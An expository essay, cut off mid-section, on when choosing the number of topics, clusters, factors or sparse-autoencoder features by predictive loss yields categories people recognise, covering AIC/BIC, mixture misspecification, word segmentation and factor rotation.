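# When does predictive fit select categories and features that people recognise?

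## What does it mean to choose units by predictive loss, and to call them human-meaningful?

Many statistical methods find categories in unlabelled data. A topic model fitted to a newspaper archive produces lists of words that tend to appear in the same articles. Cluster analysis sorts patients or customers into groups. Factor analysis reduces scores on a battery of psychological tests to a few underlying abilities, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the internal activity of a neural network into features. *Unit* here means any topic, cluster, factor or feature that a method learns, and K is the number of units in a model.

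A common way to choose K, the number of units, is to fit the model at several values and keep the one that best predicts or reconstructs data not used in the fitting. This is appealing because the choice seems to rest on the data rather than on someone's judgment. But people usually want to do more with the units than predict. They also read them, name them and base arguments on them. The K that predicts best may not yield categories that people would recognise, and both "predicts best" and "recognise" can mean several things.

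### Four kinds of model

A mixture model treats each observation as a draw from one of K probability distributions, called components, with no record of which. In the notation of *Variable Selection Methods for Model-based Clustering* (2017), the probability of an observation x is

p(x) = Σₖ τₖ pₖ(x)

where pₖ is the k-th component and the weights τₖ sum to one. The usual fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It computes how probable it is that each observation came from each component, then re-estimates the components using those probabilities as weights. Each component counts as one cluster. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Some clustering methods do without probabilities altogether; k-means, the best known, minimises the squared distances between the points and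 the centres of their clusters.

Assigning each document to a single cluster works badly, since an article on hospital budgets is about both medicine and money. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (LDA), Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) therefore let every document mix several topics, each of which is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. To generate a document, the model draws topic proportions, then for each word draws a topic from those proportions and a word from that topic. The analyst fixes the number of topics, K, in advance, and the loss is again a negative log-likelihood, this time of the words. Blei, Ng and Jordan state in a footnote that they make no "epistemological claims" for the topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions. But practitioners typically assume the topics mean something, as Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) noted in *Reading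 Tea Leaves*.

Factor analysis starts from correlations. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, and the model attributes this to an unobserved variable, a factor, on which both scores depend:

x = μ + Λz + ε

Here x is one person's list of test scores, μ is the list of average scores, z is the person's scores on the K factors, and Λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The remainder ε is noise. In the standard version, set out in *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (2025), z and ε follow normal distributions and the noise in one test is independent of the noise in the others, so the factors must account for all the correlation between tests. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood. Everyone has a score on every factor, instead of being a member of one as with clusters, so K is the number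 of dimensions rather than groups.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the activations of a neural network, the long lists of numbers by which a language model, for instance, represents each piece of text internally. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the general design. An encoder turns an activation vector x into K non-negative coefficients f, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

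‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. K is the dictionary size, often in the tens of thousands. L0, the average number of features active on one input, is far smaller. It was between 35 and 44 in the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model.

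Topic models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more closely related than their literatures suggest. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) adapted LDA to continuous data and showed that, in the limit where each data point is made up of very many tiny contributions, fitting their model amounts to minimising a standard SAE loss. They then treated the features as small "topic atoms" and used k-means to group them into as many topics as the user wanted, without retraining. So the number of units that a loss selects need not match the number of categories that a person reads.

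### Three quantities that go by the name of fit

Training loss, the loss on the data used for fitting, falls or stays level as K grows. A model with one more unit can usually match the best smaller model by leaving the extra unit unused, so its best achievable loss is no worse. In *Reconceptualising mindfulness in Cambodia*, which tested a 16-item questionnaire on 218 people, the chi-square measure of misfit fell from 1,067.9 with one factor to 46.7 with six. Because training loss favours the largest model, it can't be used alone to choose K, as *Bridging Information Criteria and Parameter Shrinkage for Model Selection* (2013) points out for factor analysis.

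Held-out loss avoids this. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest and scores it on the part set aside. For text, researchers report either the log-likelihood per word (the total log-probability of the held-out documents divided by the number of words in them) or the perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood per word)

Better predictive fit means higher log-likelihood and lower perplexity. For LDA on *New York Times* articles, Chang and colleagues report a log-likelihood per word of −7.32 with 50 topics and −7.25 with 150. With natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of about 1,510 and 1,405. A perplexity of 1,405 is equivalent to an even choice among 1,405 words at every position, from a vocabulary of 8,269.

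Held-out loss can get worse as the number of topics, K, grows. Blei and colleagues fitted a simpler model, in which each document has exactly one topic, to Associated Press newswire articles. Its held-out perplexity was 22,266 with two topics and 3.51 × 10²⁶⁴ with 200. With more topics, each topic is estimated from fewer training documents, and a new article almost always contains some word that those documents lacked. The model gives that word a probability near zero. Smoothing the word probabilities prevents this. Held-out loss therefore depends on how the analyst estimates the units as well as on how many there are.

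The procedure can also be applied to psychological tests. In *Selecting the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Haslbeck took the scores of 301 people on 19 cognitive tasks, fitted models with one to ten factors, and found that four factors gave the lowest out-of-sample error. Haslbeck had left out five other tasks so that four factors would be expected from theory. The result is therefore more a check on the method than a discovery about cognition.

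The remaining approach keeps all the data for fitting and adds a penalty for size. Two formulas dominate, the Akaike and the Bayesian information criterion:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

L is the highest likelihood the model can reach on the data, p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. The analyst picks the K with the lowest value, although some papers reverse the sign, so that a higher BIC is better, as in *Bayesian model averaging in model-based clustering and density estimation* (2015). AIC estimates how well the model would predict new data. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values the analyst considered possible beforehand, rather than calculated only at the best-fitting values. Extra parameters lower that average by adding many poor settings. *Enhancing the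 selection of a model-based clustering with external qualitative variables* (2012) gives the approximation on the log scale as log L − (p/2) log n, which is BIC divided by −2. The usual derivation needs regularity conditions that factor models violate, a problem that *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) discusses.

One study illustrates how much the choice of criterion matters. In *Many, more, most*, Janssen-de Ruijter, Mulder and colleagues (2017) fitted mixture models to eleven risk factors recorded for 270 male adolescents in a Dutch psychiatric hospital.

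| K | log L | parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2444.2 | 21 | 4930.5 | 5006.0 |
| 2 | −2396.3 | 33 | 4858.7 | 4977.4 |
| 3 | −2359.8 | 45 | 4809.5 | **4971.4** |
| 4 | −2337.5 | 57 | 4789.0 | 4994.2 |
| 5 | −2322.5 | 69 | 4783.0 | 5031.3 |
| 6 | −2308.2 | 81 | 4778.4 | 5069.9 |
| 7 | −2294.2 | 93 | **4774.3** | 5109.0 |
| 8 | −2282.9 | 105 | 4775.7 | 5153.6 |

Each additional class adds 12 parameters, so it must raise log L by more than 12 to lower AIC, and by more than 6 × log 270, or about 33.6, to lower BIC. The fourth class raises log L by 22.2, which lowers AIC but not BIC. The eighth raises it by only 11.3, which lowers neither. BIC therefore selects three classes of adolescents and AIC selects seven. The researchers kept four because a variant of AIC with a heavier penalty and a bootstrap significance test both supported that number, and because four classes made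 clinical sense. AIC and BIC are designed for different purposes, so they can disagree on other datasets too, and held-out loss serves the same purpose as AIC.

### What people mean by "meaningful"

That appeal to clinical sense is typical, and it is vague. The weakest thing it could mean is that a person can name the unit. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, define a topic as interpretable to those who can imagine a situation in which its words would belong together, with a label to record the result. On this definition two readers may give the same topic different labels without either being wrong. In their user studies, readers fastened on a few salient words and adjusted from there. This makes naming a fairly easy test to pass. Hingmire and colleagues cite a topic from an earlier study that carried the label "Categorial Grammar" although neither word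 was among its most probable ones. (Word intrusion tests, in which readers try to spot a foreign word slipped into a topic's list, check whether the words hang together, which is a slightly different matter.)

A stricter test requires the unit to match one concept on a reference list, and that concept to match no other unit. Chang and colleagues remark that a typical corpus has no agreed list of its topics, so researchers have to get one from another source. *Topic Model Diagnostics* (Chuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2013) compared 10,000 topic models with 200 concepts obtained from experts in a field.

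A unit can be easy to name and still not match a reference concept. Suppose a newspaper's librarians file articles under politics, business, sport and culture, and a topic model of the same archive has a topic whose top words are *goalkeeper*, *penalty*, *striker*, *offside* and *league*. Readers would call this topic football, but the librarians have no such heading. The model also has separate topics for tennis and cycling, so three easily named units correspond to one reference concept, sport.

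Whether that is a defect depends on what someone wants the topics for, and "meaningful" can also mean useful for a purpose. A sports editor might prefer the football topic to the librarians' heading. Thompson and Mimno, in *Authorless Topic Models*, describe a sharper conflict between users who want topics that bring out the differences between authors and users who want themes that cut across authors. For the second group, a topic that merely identifies one writer gets in the way. No single K, or single model, will suit both groups. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing an SAE's dictionary size to fit the task.

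Some purposes don't require anyone to understand the units. Blei and colleagues replaced the 15,818 word counts in a news classification task with 50 topic weights and lost little accuracy, and in most cases gained some. But most people use topic models to discover categories for people to read. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) reviewed a random sample of studies from outside computer science and found that 94% used topics for this purpose.

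### Splits and merges

When units fail to match reference concepts, they mostly fail in two ways. In a *split*, several units divide one reference concept among them, as with sport above. In a *merge*, one unit joins several reference concepts. Here is an invented case with six animals:

| Animal | People's category | Model's unit |
|---|---|---|
| robin | bird | A |
| eagle | bird | A |
| duck | bird | B |
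| penguin | bird | B |
| trout | fish | C |
| frog | amphibian | C |

The model has split *bird* into units A and B and merged *fish* with *amphibian* in unit C. Precision and recall measure this splitting and merging. A unit's precision for a concept is the share of the unit's members that belong to the concept, and its recall is the share of the concept's members that the unit contains. For *bird*, unit A has precision 2/2 = 1 and recall 2/4 = 0.5. High precision with low recall indicates a split. For *fish*, unit C has precision 1/2 = 0.5 and recall 1/1 = 1, and this reverse pattern indicates a merge.

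Hoyle and colleagues use a version of this for whole models, after assigning each document to its most probable topic. *Purity* is the share of items that carry the most common human label in their unit. Here that is two items in A, two in B and one in C, so purity is 5/6. *Inverse purity* is calculated the same way with labels and units swapped, which gives 4/6. Both measures are necessary because a model that put each animal in its own unit would have a purity of 1 but an inverse purity of only 3/6.

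Some failures are neither splits nor merges. Chuang and colleagues sorted mismatches into fused topics (merges), repeated topics (close to splits), junk topics (units that match no concept) and missing topics (concepts that no unit matches).

Research on SAEs defines "splitting" by comparing two dictionaries, not by comparing a dictionary with a human list. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as the replacement of one broad feature in a small dictionary by several narrower, barely overlapping ones in a larger dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with none for punctuation in general. Compared with a human list, those features count as a split if the list contains "punctuation", and as two exact matches if it contains "comma" and "question mark".

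According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a dictionary with too few features tends to merge features that occur together. But the network under study may itself have merged them, in which case a dictionary that does the same describes the network correctly even though it fails to match the list. Even in the table of animals, what counts as a match depends on who drew up the categories. If people had distinguished land birds from water birds, A and B would both be exact matches, and only C would need explaining.

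## Why can the best predictor have too many or too few categories?

When learned units don't match people's categories, the categories may be wrong. Simulations rule out this explanation because a statistician generates the data from known groups, say three, then hides the labels and checks whether a procedure finds three. Choosing the number of groups, K, by predictive fit can fail even this test, and the theory of model selection explains why.

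### When the assumed shape is right

The most favourable case is a mixture model whose components have exactly the shape of the real groups. A Bayesian analyst can give every possible number of components, K, a prior probability and use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with the data. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, call this a mixture of finite mixtures. Nobile proved in a 1994 doctoral thesis that the posterior probability of the true K approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that only one set of components can produce each mixture. An unnecessary component improves the fit only by chance and spreads the prior over many extra settings that fit badly, so values of K that are too large become less and less probable.

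Miller and Harrison drew between 50 and 1,000 points from three Gaussian groups, and the posterior concentrated on three groups. They also analysed the activity of 1,081 genes in 72 leukaemia patients. The most probable number of clusters was again three, and for all but a few patients the clusters matched three subtypes of the disease that medical researchers had already distinguished. Small samples can leave the number uncertain, though. For the velocities of 82 galaxies, a standard test case, the most probable numbers of components were five and six, each with a probability of only 0.19.

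A popular alternative, the Dirichlet process mixture, assumes infinitely many components, of which any finite dataset uses only some. Before any data arrive, the expected number of clusters among n observations is

E(clusters) = Σᵢ α / (α + i − 1), for i = 1, …, n

where α controls how readily new clusters appear. With α = 1 this gives 7.5 clusters for 1,000 observations and 9.8 for 10,000. Miller and Harrison had shown in earlier work that when a finite number of groups generated the data, the posterior typically fails to settle on that number. In their simulations the surplus took the form of tiny extra clusters beside the three real ones. Yet the two models' estimates of the overall distribution were remarkably similar, and both approached the truth as the data grew. Predictive fit therefore gave little reason to prefer the model with the right K.

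*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) tests how much this matters in practice, using 50 datasets of 10,000 points drawn from four groups. The Dirichlet process tended to produce more than four clusters. But analysts usually condense the posterior into one representative clustering, and two of the methods for this returned exactly four clusters for all 50 datasets. The paper also cites newer proofs that the posterior settles on the true number if the analyst gives α its own prior or adjusts it to the sample size. It is unclear whether those proofs cover the Gaussian mixtures that people mostly use. So when the components have the right shape, extra clusters are a real but fairly small problem.

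### Predicting well and finding the right number are different goals

Most analysts who choose K by predictive fit compare held-out loss rather than compute a posterior on K. A common version is leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a fit to all the others. *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* (Stone, 1977) showed that in large samples this method selects the same model as AIC, if the analyst fits each model by maximum likelihood and scores predictions by their log-probability.

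When two regular models differ by one parameter whose true value is zero, and the sample is reasonably large, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding that parameter follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC selects the larger model when this quantity exceeds 2, which happens with probability 0.157, the figure that *Prediction of cancer survival for cohorts of patients most recently diagnosed* also gives. More data do not lower this probability. With ten independent useless parameters to choose from, AIC will keep at least one about 82% of the time. BIC instead requires the quantity to exceed log n, so the probability of keeping a single useless parameter falls from 0.032 at 100 observations to 0.009 at 1,000, and approaches zero as the sample grows.

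(An extra mixture component is not a regular case. If its weight is zero, its mean and variance have no effect on the data, and the chi-squared calculation breaks down. So 0.157 is not the rate at which AIC produces false clusters.)

AIC tolerates useless parameters because it aims for accurate prediction. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* points out that including a spurious variable generally harms predictions less than leaving out a relevant one. In a regular model fitted to n observations, estimating one useless parameter worsens predictions by about 1/(2n) nats per new observation (a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms). With 1,000 observations that is 0.0005 nats, which is too little for a forecaster to notice, but the extra parameter still gives anyone who wants to name the units one more to name.

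Holding out more data helps, but the amount required is surprising. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports a result of Shao's on this. If the analyst trains on m of the n observations, cross-validation behaves in large samples like a criterion whose penalty per parameter is

1 + n/m

On the same scale, AIC's penalty is 2 and BIC's is log n. Leave-one-out cross-validation has a penalty of almost exactly 2, and the usual ten-fold scheme, which trains on nine tenths of the data, has a penalty of 2.1. With 1,000 observations, BIC's penalty is 6.9, and an analyst would have to train on about 170 observations and test on the other 830 to match it. Hardly anyone does this because it seems to waste data, which it does when the goal is prediction.

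Whether the extra parameters matter depends on what the analyst wants to know. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) argues that predictive optimality does not settle the choice of criterion. Some variables are irrelevant to an outcome, and a scientist's main purpose may be to find out which. A criterion that sometimes keeps irrelevant variables, however large the sample, does not serve that purpose. In AIC's favour, *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020) reports that if none of the candidate models is exactly right, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation predict as well as the best candidate in the long run, whereas BIC can predict worse. I think both points are correct, because they concern different goals.

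The clearest proof that the two goals conflict comes from regression. The lasso predicts one variable from many others by choosing coefficients θ that minimise

(1/n) ‖y − Xθ‖² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects variables, and a larger λ selects fewer. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) considers a case that should be easy, in which only one candidate variable is correlated with the target, the rest are independent noise, and the number of candidates grows with the sample size. When λ is set to the value that minimises error on new data, which is the value cross-validation tries to estimate, the probability of selecting the wrong set of variables tends to 1 as the sample grows, because noise variables are selected along with the real one. With a larger λ, the lasso can find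 the right set.

The conflict arises because a larger λ keeps out more noise but also shrinks the coefficient of the variable that matters, which harms prediction. The λ that predicts best is therefore too small to exclude all the noise. Many sparse autoencoders use the same sum of absolute values as their penalty S(f), but the theorem is about regression on observed variables and does not directly carry over to them.

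### When the assumed shape is slightly wrong

Real groups are never exactly Gaussian, and Nobile's guarantee does not survive even a small departure. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved this for a wide class of mixtures. Let f₀ be the distribution that generates the data, Ψ the family of component shapes that the analyst assumes (all Gaussians, for instance), and Π the analyst's prior and posterior probabilities. If f₀ is not a finite mixture of members of Ψ, then under the assumptions below, with probability one,

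Π(K = k | X₁, …, X_N) → 0 as N → ∞, for every finite k

The posterior doesn't settle on a number that is somewhat too high. It abandons every number in turn.

One assumption concerns the prior. For every ε > 0, it must give positive probability to the mixtures f for which

KL(f₀, f) = E[log f₀(X) − log f(X)] < ε

where the expectation is over data from f₀. This is the average log-probability per observation that one loses by using f in place of the truth. In effect, mixtures with enough components must be able to imitate f₀ as closely as one likes. The other assumptions concern Ψ. Similar parameters must give similar distributions, each mixture must have a unique set of components, and a component whose parameters run off to extremes must become either arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily narrow. Gaussians with unknown means and covariances meet all three conditions.

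The proof first uses a 1965 theorem of Schwartz's, by which the assumption about the prior guarantees that the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to f₀. Cai and colleagues then show that, for any k, mixtures with at most k components cannot come arbitrarily close to f₀. Suppose that a sequence of them did. If the parameters stayed within bounds, the limit would itself be a mixture of at most k components, which f₀ is not. If some parameters went to extremes while their component's weight did not shrink to zero, that component would flatten out or collapse to a spike, and the sequence could not converge to f₀. So all mixtures of at most k components stay at least some fixed distance from f₀, and the posterior eventually gives them almost no probability. Similarly, polygons inscribed in a circle can come arbitrarily close to it only if there is no limit on their number of sides.

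Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to up to 10,000 simulated observations from one or two groups. The posterior settled on the right number of groups when they were Gaussian, but the inferred number kept rising as observations were added when the groups followed the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. It also rose when 99% of the data came from two Gaussian groups and 1% from a Laplace distribution.

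The same happened with gene expression data. For mouse brain cells, each described by 558 genes, the posterior matched the known number of cell types on a subset of 100 cells, then shifted to larger and larger K as the subset grew towards all 3,008. Data from 203 samples of human lung tissue showed the same pattern. At any one reasonably large sample size the posterior looked concentrated, so an analyst with a single dataset would see no sign of the problem. The agreement at 100 cells is weak evidence for the method, because a sample that small may not reveal the misfit. Miller and Harrison's success with 72 leukaemia patients is less reassuring for the same reason.

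Capping the number of components, K, does not solve the problem, because the posterior typically concentrates on the maximum the prior allows. Cai and colleagues allowed between one and six components for data from two Laplace groups, and the posterior concentrated on six. The theorem also applies to more flexible component shapes, unless the shape is exactly right. That leaves other kinds of remedy, such as merging components after fitting.

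### How many observations it takes

The theorem gives no sample sizes, but simple arithmetic does. Suppose that one real group is slightly skewed. A single Gaussian fits it well, and a second Gaussian raises the fitted log-likelihood by 0.01 nats per observation, which means that the typical observation becomes about 1% more probable. The second component has a mean, a variance and a weight, so it costs three parameters. If the gain per observation stays the same as the data accumulate, the two criteria split the group when

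AIC: 0.01 n > 3

BIC: 0.01 n > (3/2) log n

AIC therefore splits it beyond 300 observations and BIC beyond about 1,040.

Now suppose there really are two groups, but they overlap so much that adding a second component improves the fit by only 0.0005 nats per observation. Two Gaussian groups of equal size and spread produce about this gain when their means are 1.2 standard deviations apart, and their combined histogram has a single peak. AIC selects one component up to 6,000 observations, and BIC does so up to about 31,000.

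| Real structure | Gain from a second component | AIC uses two beyond | BIC uses two beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skewed group | 0.01 nats | 300 | about 1,040 |
| Two overlapping groups | 0.0005 nats | 6,000 | about 31,000 |

With 2,000 observations, both criteria wrongly split the single skewed group and merge the two real groups that overlap. A stricter or more lenient penalty can't fix both errors, because any penalty strict enough to keep the skewed group whole also merges the overlapping groups.

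These thresholds depend on the gain per observation, the number of parameters and the sample size, not on what people recognise. A biologist may know for certain that the skewed group is one species and the overlapping pair are two, but the calculation does not use this knowledge. Fitting two Gaussians to the skewed group and one to the overlapping pair is still reasonable for prediction, because the second Gaussian captures a real skew and a single Gaussian describes the pair almost perfectly.

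The arithmetic also shows why the posterior on K diverges. The total gain from a component grows in proportion to n, while BIC's penalty grows only like log n, so any fixed gain per observation, however small, exceeds the penalty once n is large enough. When the assumed shape is wrong, adding another component always brings a further small gain.

### What the extra units look like

Chaumeny and colleagues examined how components of the wrong shape affect the clusters. They generated 10,000 points from four groups, one of which had correlated variables, and fitted components that do not allow for correlation, as is often done to save computing time. The model used four components to cover the correlated group. The summary method that reduced the surplus most consistently still gave seven clusters for most datasets, matching the three intact groups plus the four fragments. The methods that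 had removed the Dirichlet process's tiny clusters could not remove these fragments, because they were large and fitted the data well.

Chaumeny and colleagues then clustered the mouse brain cells, which biologists sort into seven types, using the ten most variable genes. When the components allowed for correlation between genes, the most probable number of clusters was eight. Without correlation it was 16, or 18 with a Dirichlet process, and these clusters were roughly subdivisions of the larger ones. They conjecture that a misspecified mixture mostly splits real clusters, so people can still interpret the result. They note that they tested only components that were too simple, not ones with an altogether different shape.

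Their results also suggest that a nearly correct K is little evidence that the clusters are the right ones. They measured agreement with the seven cell types by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Most of the clusterings with correlation scored 0.37 or 0.38, and those without scored 0.33 to 0.35. Eight clusters therefore reproduced the seven cell types only slightly better than twice as many did.

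An analyst who wants to seem neutral may give the component means a very wide prior. Miller and Harrison warn that this favours smaller values of K, and so can merge groups, because each additional component spreads its prior probability over regions with no data. They also remark that in many applications, such as clustering documents or images, the groups are purely notional, so it is meaningless to ask for the true number of components.

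### How a wrong assumption merges words

Misspecification can also merge units on a large scale. Infants have to work out where words begin and end, because speech has no reliable pauses between them. Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), in *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation*, studied how an ideal statistical learner would do this. They wrote 9,790 utterances addressed to children aged 13 to 23 months as strings of speech sounds, without word boundaries. The learned units are words, and K is the vocabulary size, which the model infers along with the boundaries.

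Their simpler model, the unigram model, is a Dirichlet process that treats each word as independent of the word before it. Its F score on word tokens was 53.8. F combines the precision P and recall R of the proposed words as 2PR/(P + R), and 100 is perfect. Nearly all the boundaries it proposed were real, but it missed more than a third of the real ones. It joined common phrases such as *what's that*, *do you* and *in the house* into single words.

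For example, *that* makes up 2.4% of the words in the corpus but 46% of the words that follow *what's*. A model that assumes words are independent can express this link only by storing *whatsthat* as one word, which raises the probability of the data.

Goldwater and colleagues ruled out other explanations. They shuffled all the words in the corpus, which made the independence assumption true, and the same model scored 95.6. They also gave the model strong information about which words were in the real vocabulary, and it still scored only 68.2, with phrases making up 13% of its vocabulary. The search for a good segmentation had not failed either, because on the original corpus the model gave its own wrong segmentation a log-probability about 21,800 higher than that of the correct one.

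This last finding explains why an older unigram system by Brent scored 68.2 on the same corpus while merging far fewer words. Goldwater and colleagues evaluated their own, worse segmentation under Brent's model and found that it had a higher probability than the segmentation Brent's algorithm had produced. Brent's system did better only because its search stopped short of the best-fitting answer, so better optimisation can produce worse units when the model's assumption is wrong.

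Their second model, the bigram model, lets the probability of each word depend on the word before it.

| Model and data | Boundary precision | Boundary recall | Word score F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, real word order | 92.4 | 62.2 | 53.8 |
| Bigram, real word order | 90.3 | 80.8 | 72.3 |
| Unigram, shuffled words | 95.7 | 99.8 | 95.6 |

The new assumption cut the share of proposed words that were really phrases from 29% to 12%. *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* (Hu and Guo, 2025) reimplemented both models and also found that the bigram model did better.

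An analyst who judged the two models by vocabulary size (K) alone would have picked the worse one, the unigram model. The corpus contains 1,321 distinct words. The unigram model found 1,331, almost exactly the right number, but 31% of its entries were phrases and another 12% were not words at all. The bigram model found 1,148.

Some of these errors are debatable. Goldwater and colleagues note that young children seem to treat *thank you*, *bye bye* and *look at this* as single units, and that even adults may sometimes do so with *did you*. The bigram model also makes the opposite error, splitting off plural, past-tense and *-ing* endings as separate words. These endings count as mistakes when checked against a list of words, but a linguist would recognise many of them as morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning.

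## Can predictive loss determine the units, or only the space they span?

A model can have the right number of units and predict as well as possible while the units themselves remain arbitrary. In factor analysis, for example, suppose that scores on two verbal and two numerical tests depend on two abilities. A psychologist can describe these as verbal ability and numerical ability, or as general ability and how much stronger someone is with words than with numbers. Under the standard factor model, both two-factor descriptions fit any set of scores equally well, so predictive loss can't be used to choose between them.

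### Why every rotation fits equally well

In the standard model, x = μ + Λz + ε, the test scores follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix

Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ is the table of loadings, and Ψ holds the variances of the noise ε, called unique variances because no other test shares them. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which turns the factor axes without stretching them, so that RRᵀ = I. If ΛR replaces Λ, then

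(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

and Σ stays the same. A normal distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so the model gives the same probability as before to every possible dataset, old or new. Training loss, held-out likelihood, AIC and BIC are therefore identical for every R.

With the four tests, a rotation of 45 degrees turns each loading of 0.8 into two loadings of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57:

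| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General | Verbal versus numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Number series | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For vocabulary and reading, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on the original axes and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 on the rotated ones. For vocabulary and arithmetic, it is 0 on the original axes and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 on the rotated ones. Each test's unique variance is 0.36 on both sets of axes. The rotation changes only the description of people. Someone one standard deviation above average in both abilities scores (1, 1) on the verbal and numerical factors, but (1.41, 0) on the general and contrast factors.

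With K uncorrelated factors, there are K(K − 1)/2 such angles to choose, or 45 for ten factors. If the factors may also correlate, any invertible K × K matrix can replace R, and *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) states that at least K² constraints are needed to remove this freedom. Statisticians have known the basic result since the 1950s. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) quote a colleague who asked "how on Earth can we interpret them?" about factors that anyone may rotate without consequence.

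Emotion research has a real example of two sets of axes that span the same space. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes a model of mood with two axes, valence (bad to good) and arousal (sleepy to alert). A later model rotates these axes by 45 degrees and names them positive affect (sluggish to excited) and negative affect (relaxed to distressed). On the rotated axes, feeling good without being especially alert lies halfway between high positive affect and low negative affect, rather than at the end of either axis.

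An estimated principal component can point partly outside the space that the true factors span, or in the wrong direction inside that space. *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) shows that an analyst can estimate the size of the error outside the space, but that with two or more factors, and no further assumptions about how they are distributed, the data place no limit on the error inside it.

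Fixing the axes still doesn't determine people's scores on the factors. According to *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026), the squared correlation between a factor and its best linear estimate is always below 1. It is 0.78 for the verbal factor in the four-test example.

### Nonlinear models have even more freedom

Factors such as an object's size and position do not combine linearly to make an image. A common model for images is the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one neural network encodes each image as a short list of numbers and another reconstructs the image from that list. Researchers call the list *disentangled* if each number responds to a single factor. Many hoped that a suitable loss would produce a disentangled list without labels.

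Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised learning cannot recover the independent factors behind the data without further assumptions. If images come from two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A decoder that undoes f and then draws the image as before produces the same distribution of images from these entangled units, so no number of images can distinguish this model from the original.

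We can build such an f from an ordinary rotation. We convert each factor to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable. We then rotate those values, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and convert back. For example, an object at the 50th percentile for size and the 90th for vertical position in the picture has normal values of 0 and 1.28. A 45-degree rotation turns these into −0.91 and 0.91, which correspond to the 18th and 82nd percentiles. For an object of the same size at the 50th percentile for vertical position, both units would be at the 50th percentile. So moving the object without resizing it changes both units.

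The theorem allows success on particular data, but it implies that any success depends on assumptions about the model and on the data happening to satisfy them.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether current methods worked anyway. They trained 12,600 models, using six variants of the VAE, seven image datasets with known factors and six strengths of regularisation, with 50 random seeds for each combination. All the models had the same architecture and ten units. The researchers compared these units with the known factors using six measures of disentanglement. They then checked whether they could pick out the good models without those factors, from the reconstruction error, a bound on the likelihood or similar scores. Some of these scores correlated with disentanglement, but in no consistent pattern.

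On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Labels on one dataset helped little in choosing a setting for another. A setting chosen with labels did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and measure, but in only 59.3% on a different dataset, where chance would give about 50%.

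These were small models of mostly artificial images, and the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The theorem still holds, so researchers have since looked for assumptions that fix the axes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) describes two kinds of assumption, one about the function that turns factors into data and one about the distribution of the factors.

### Non-Gaussian sources

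Independent component analysis (ICA) began as a method for separating mixed signals, such as the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. It assumes the observed signals are x = As, where the sources s are independent and A is an unknown mixing matrix.

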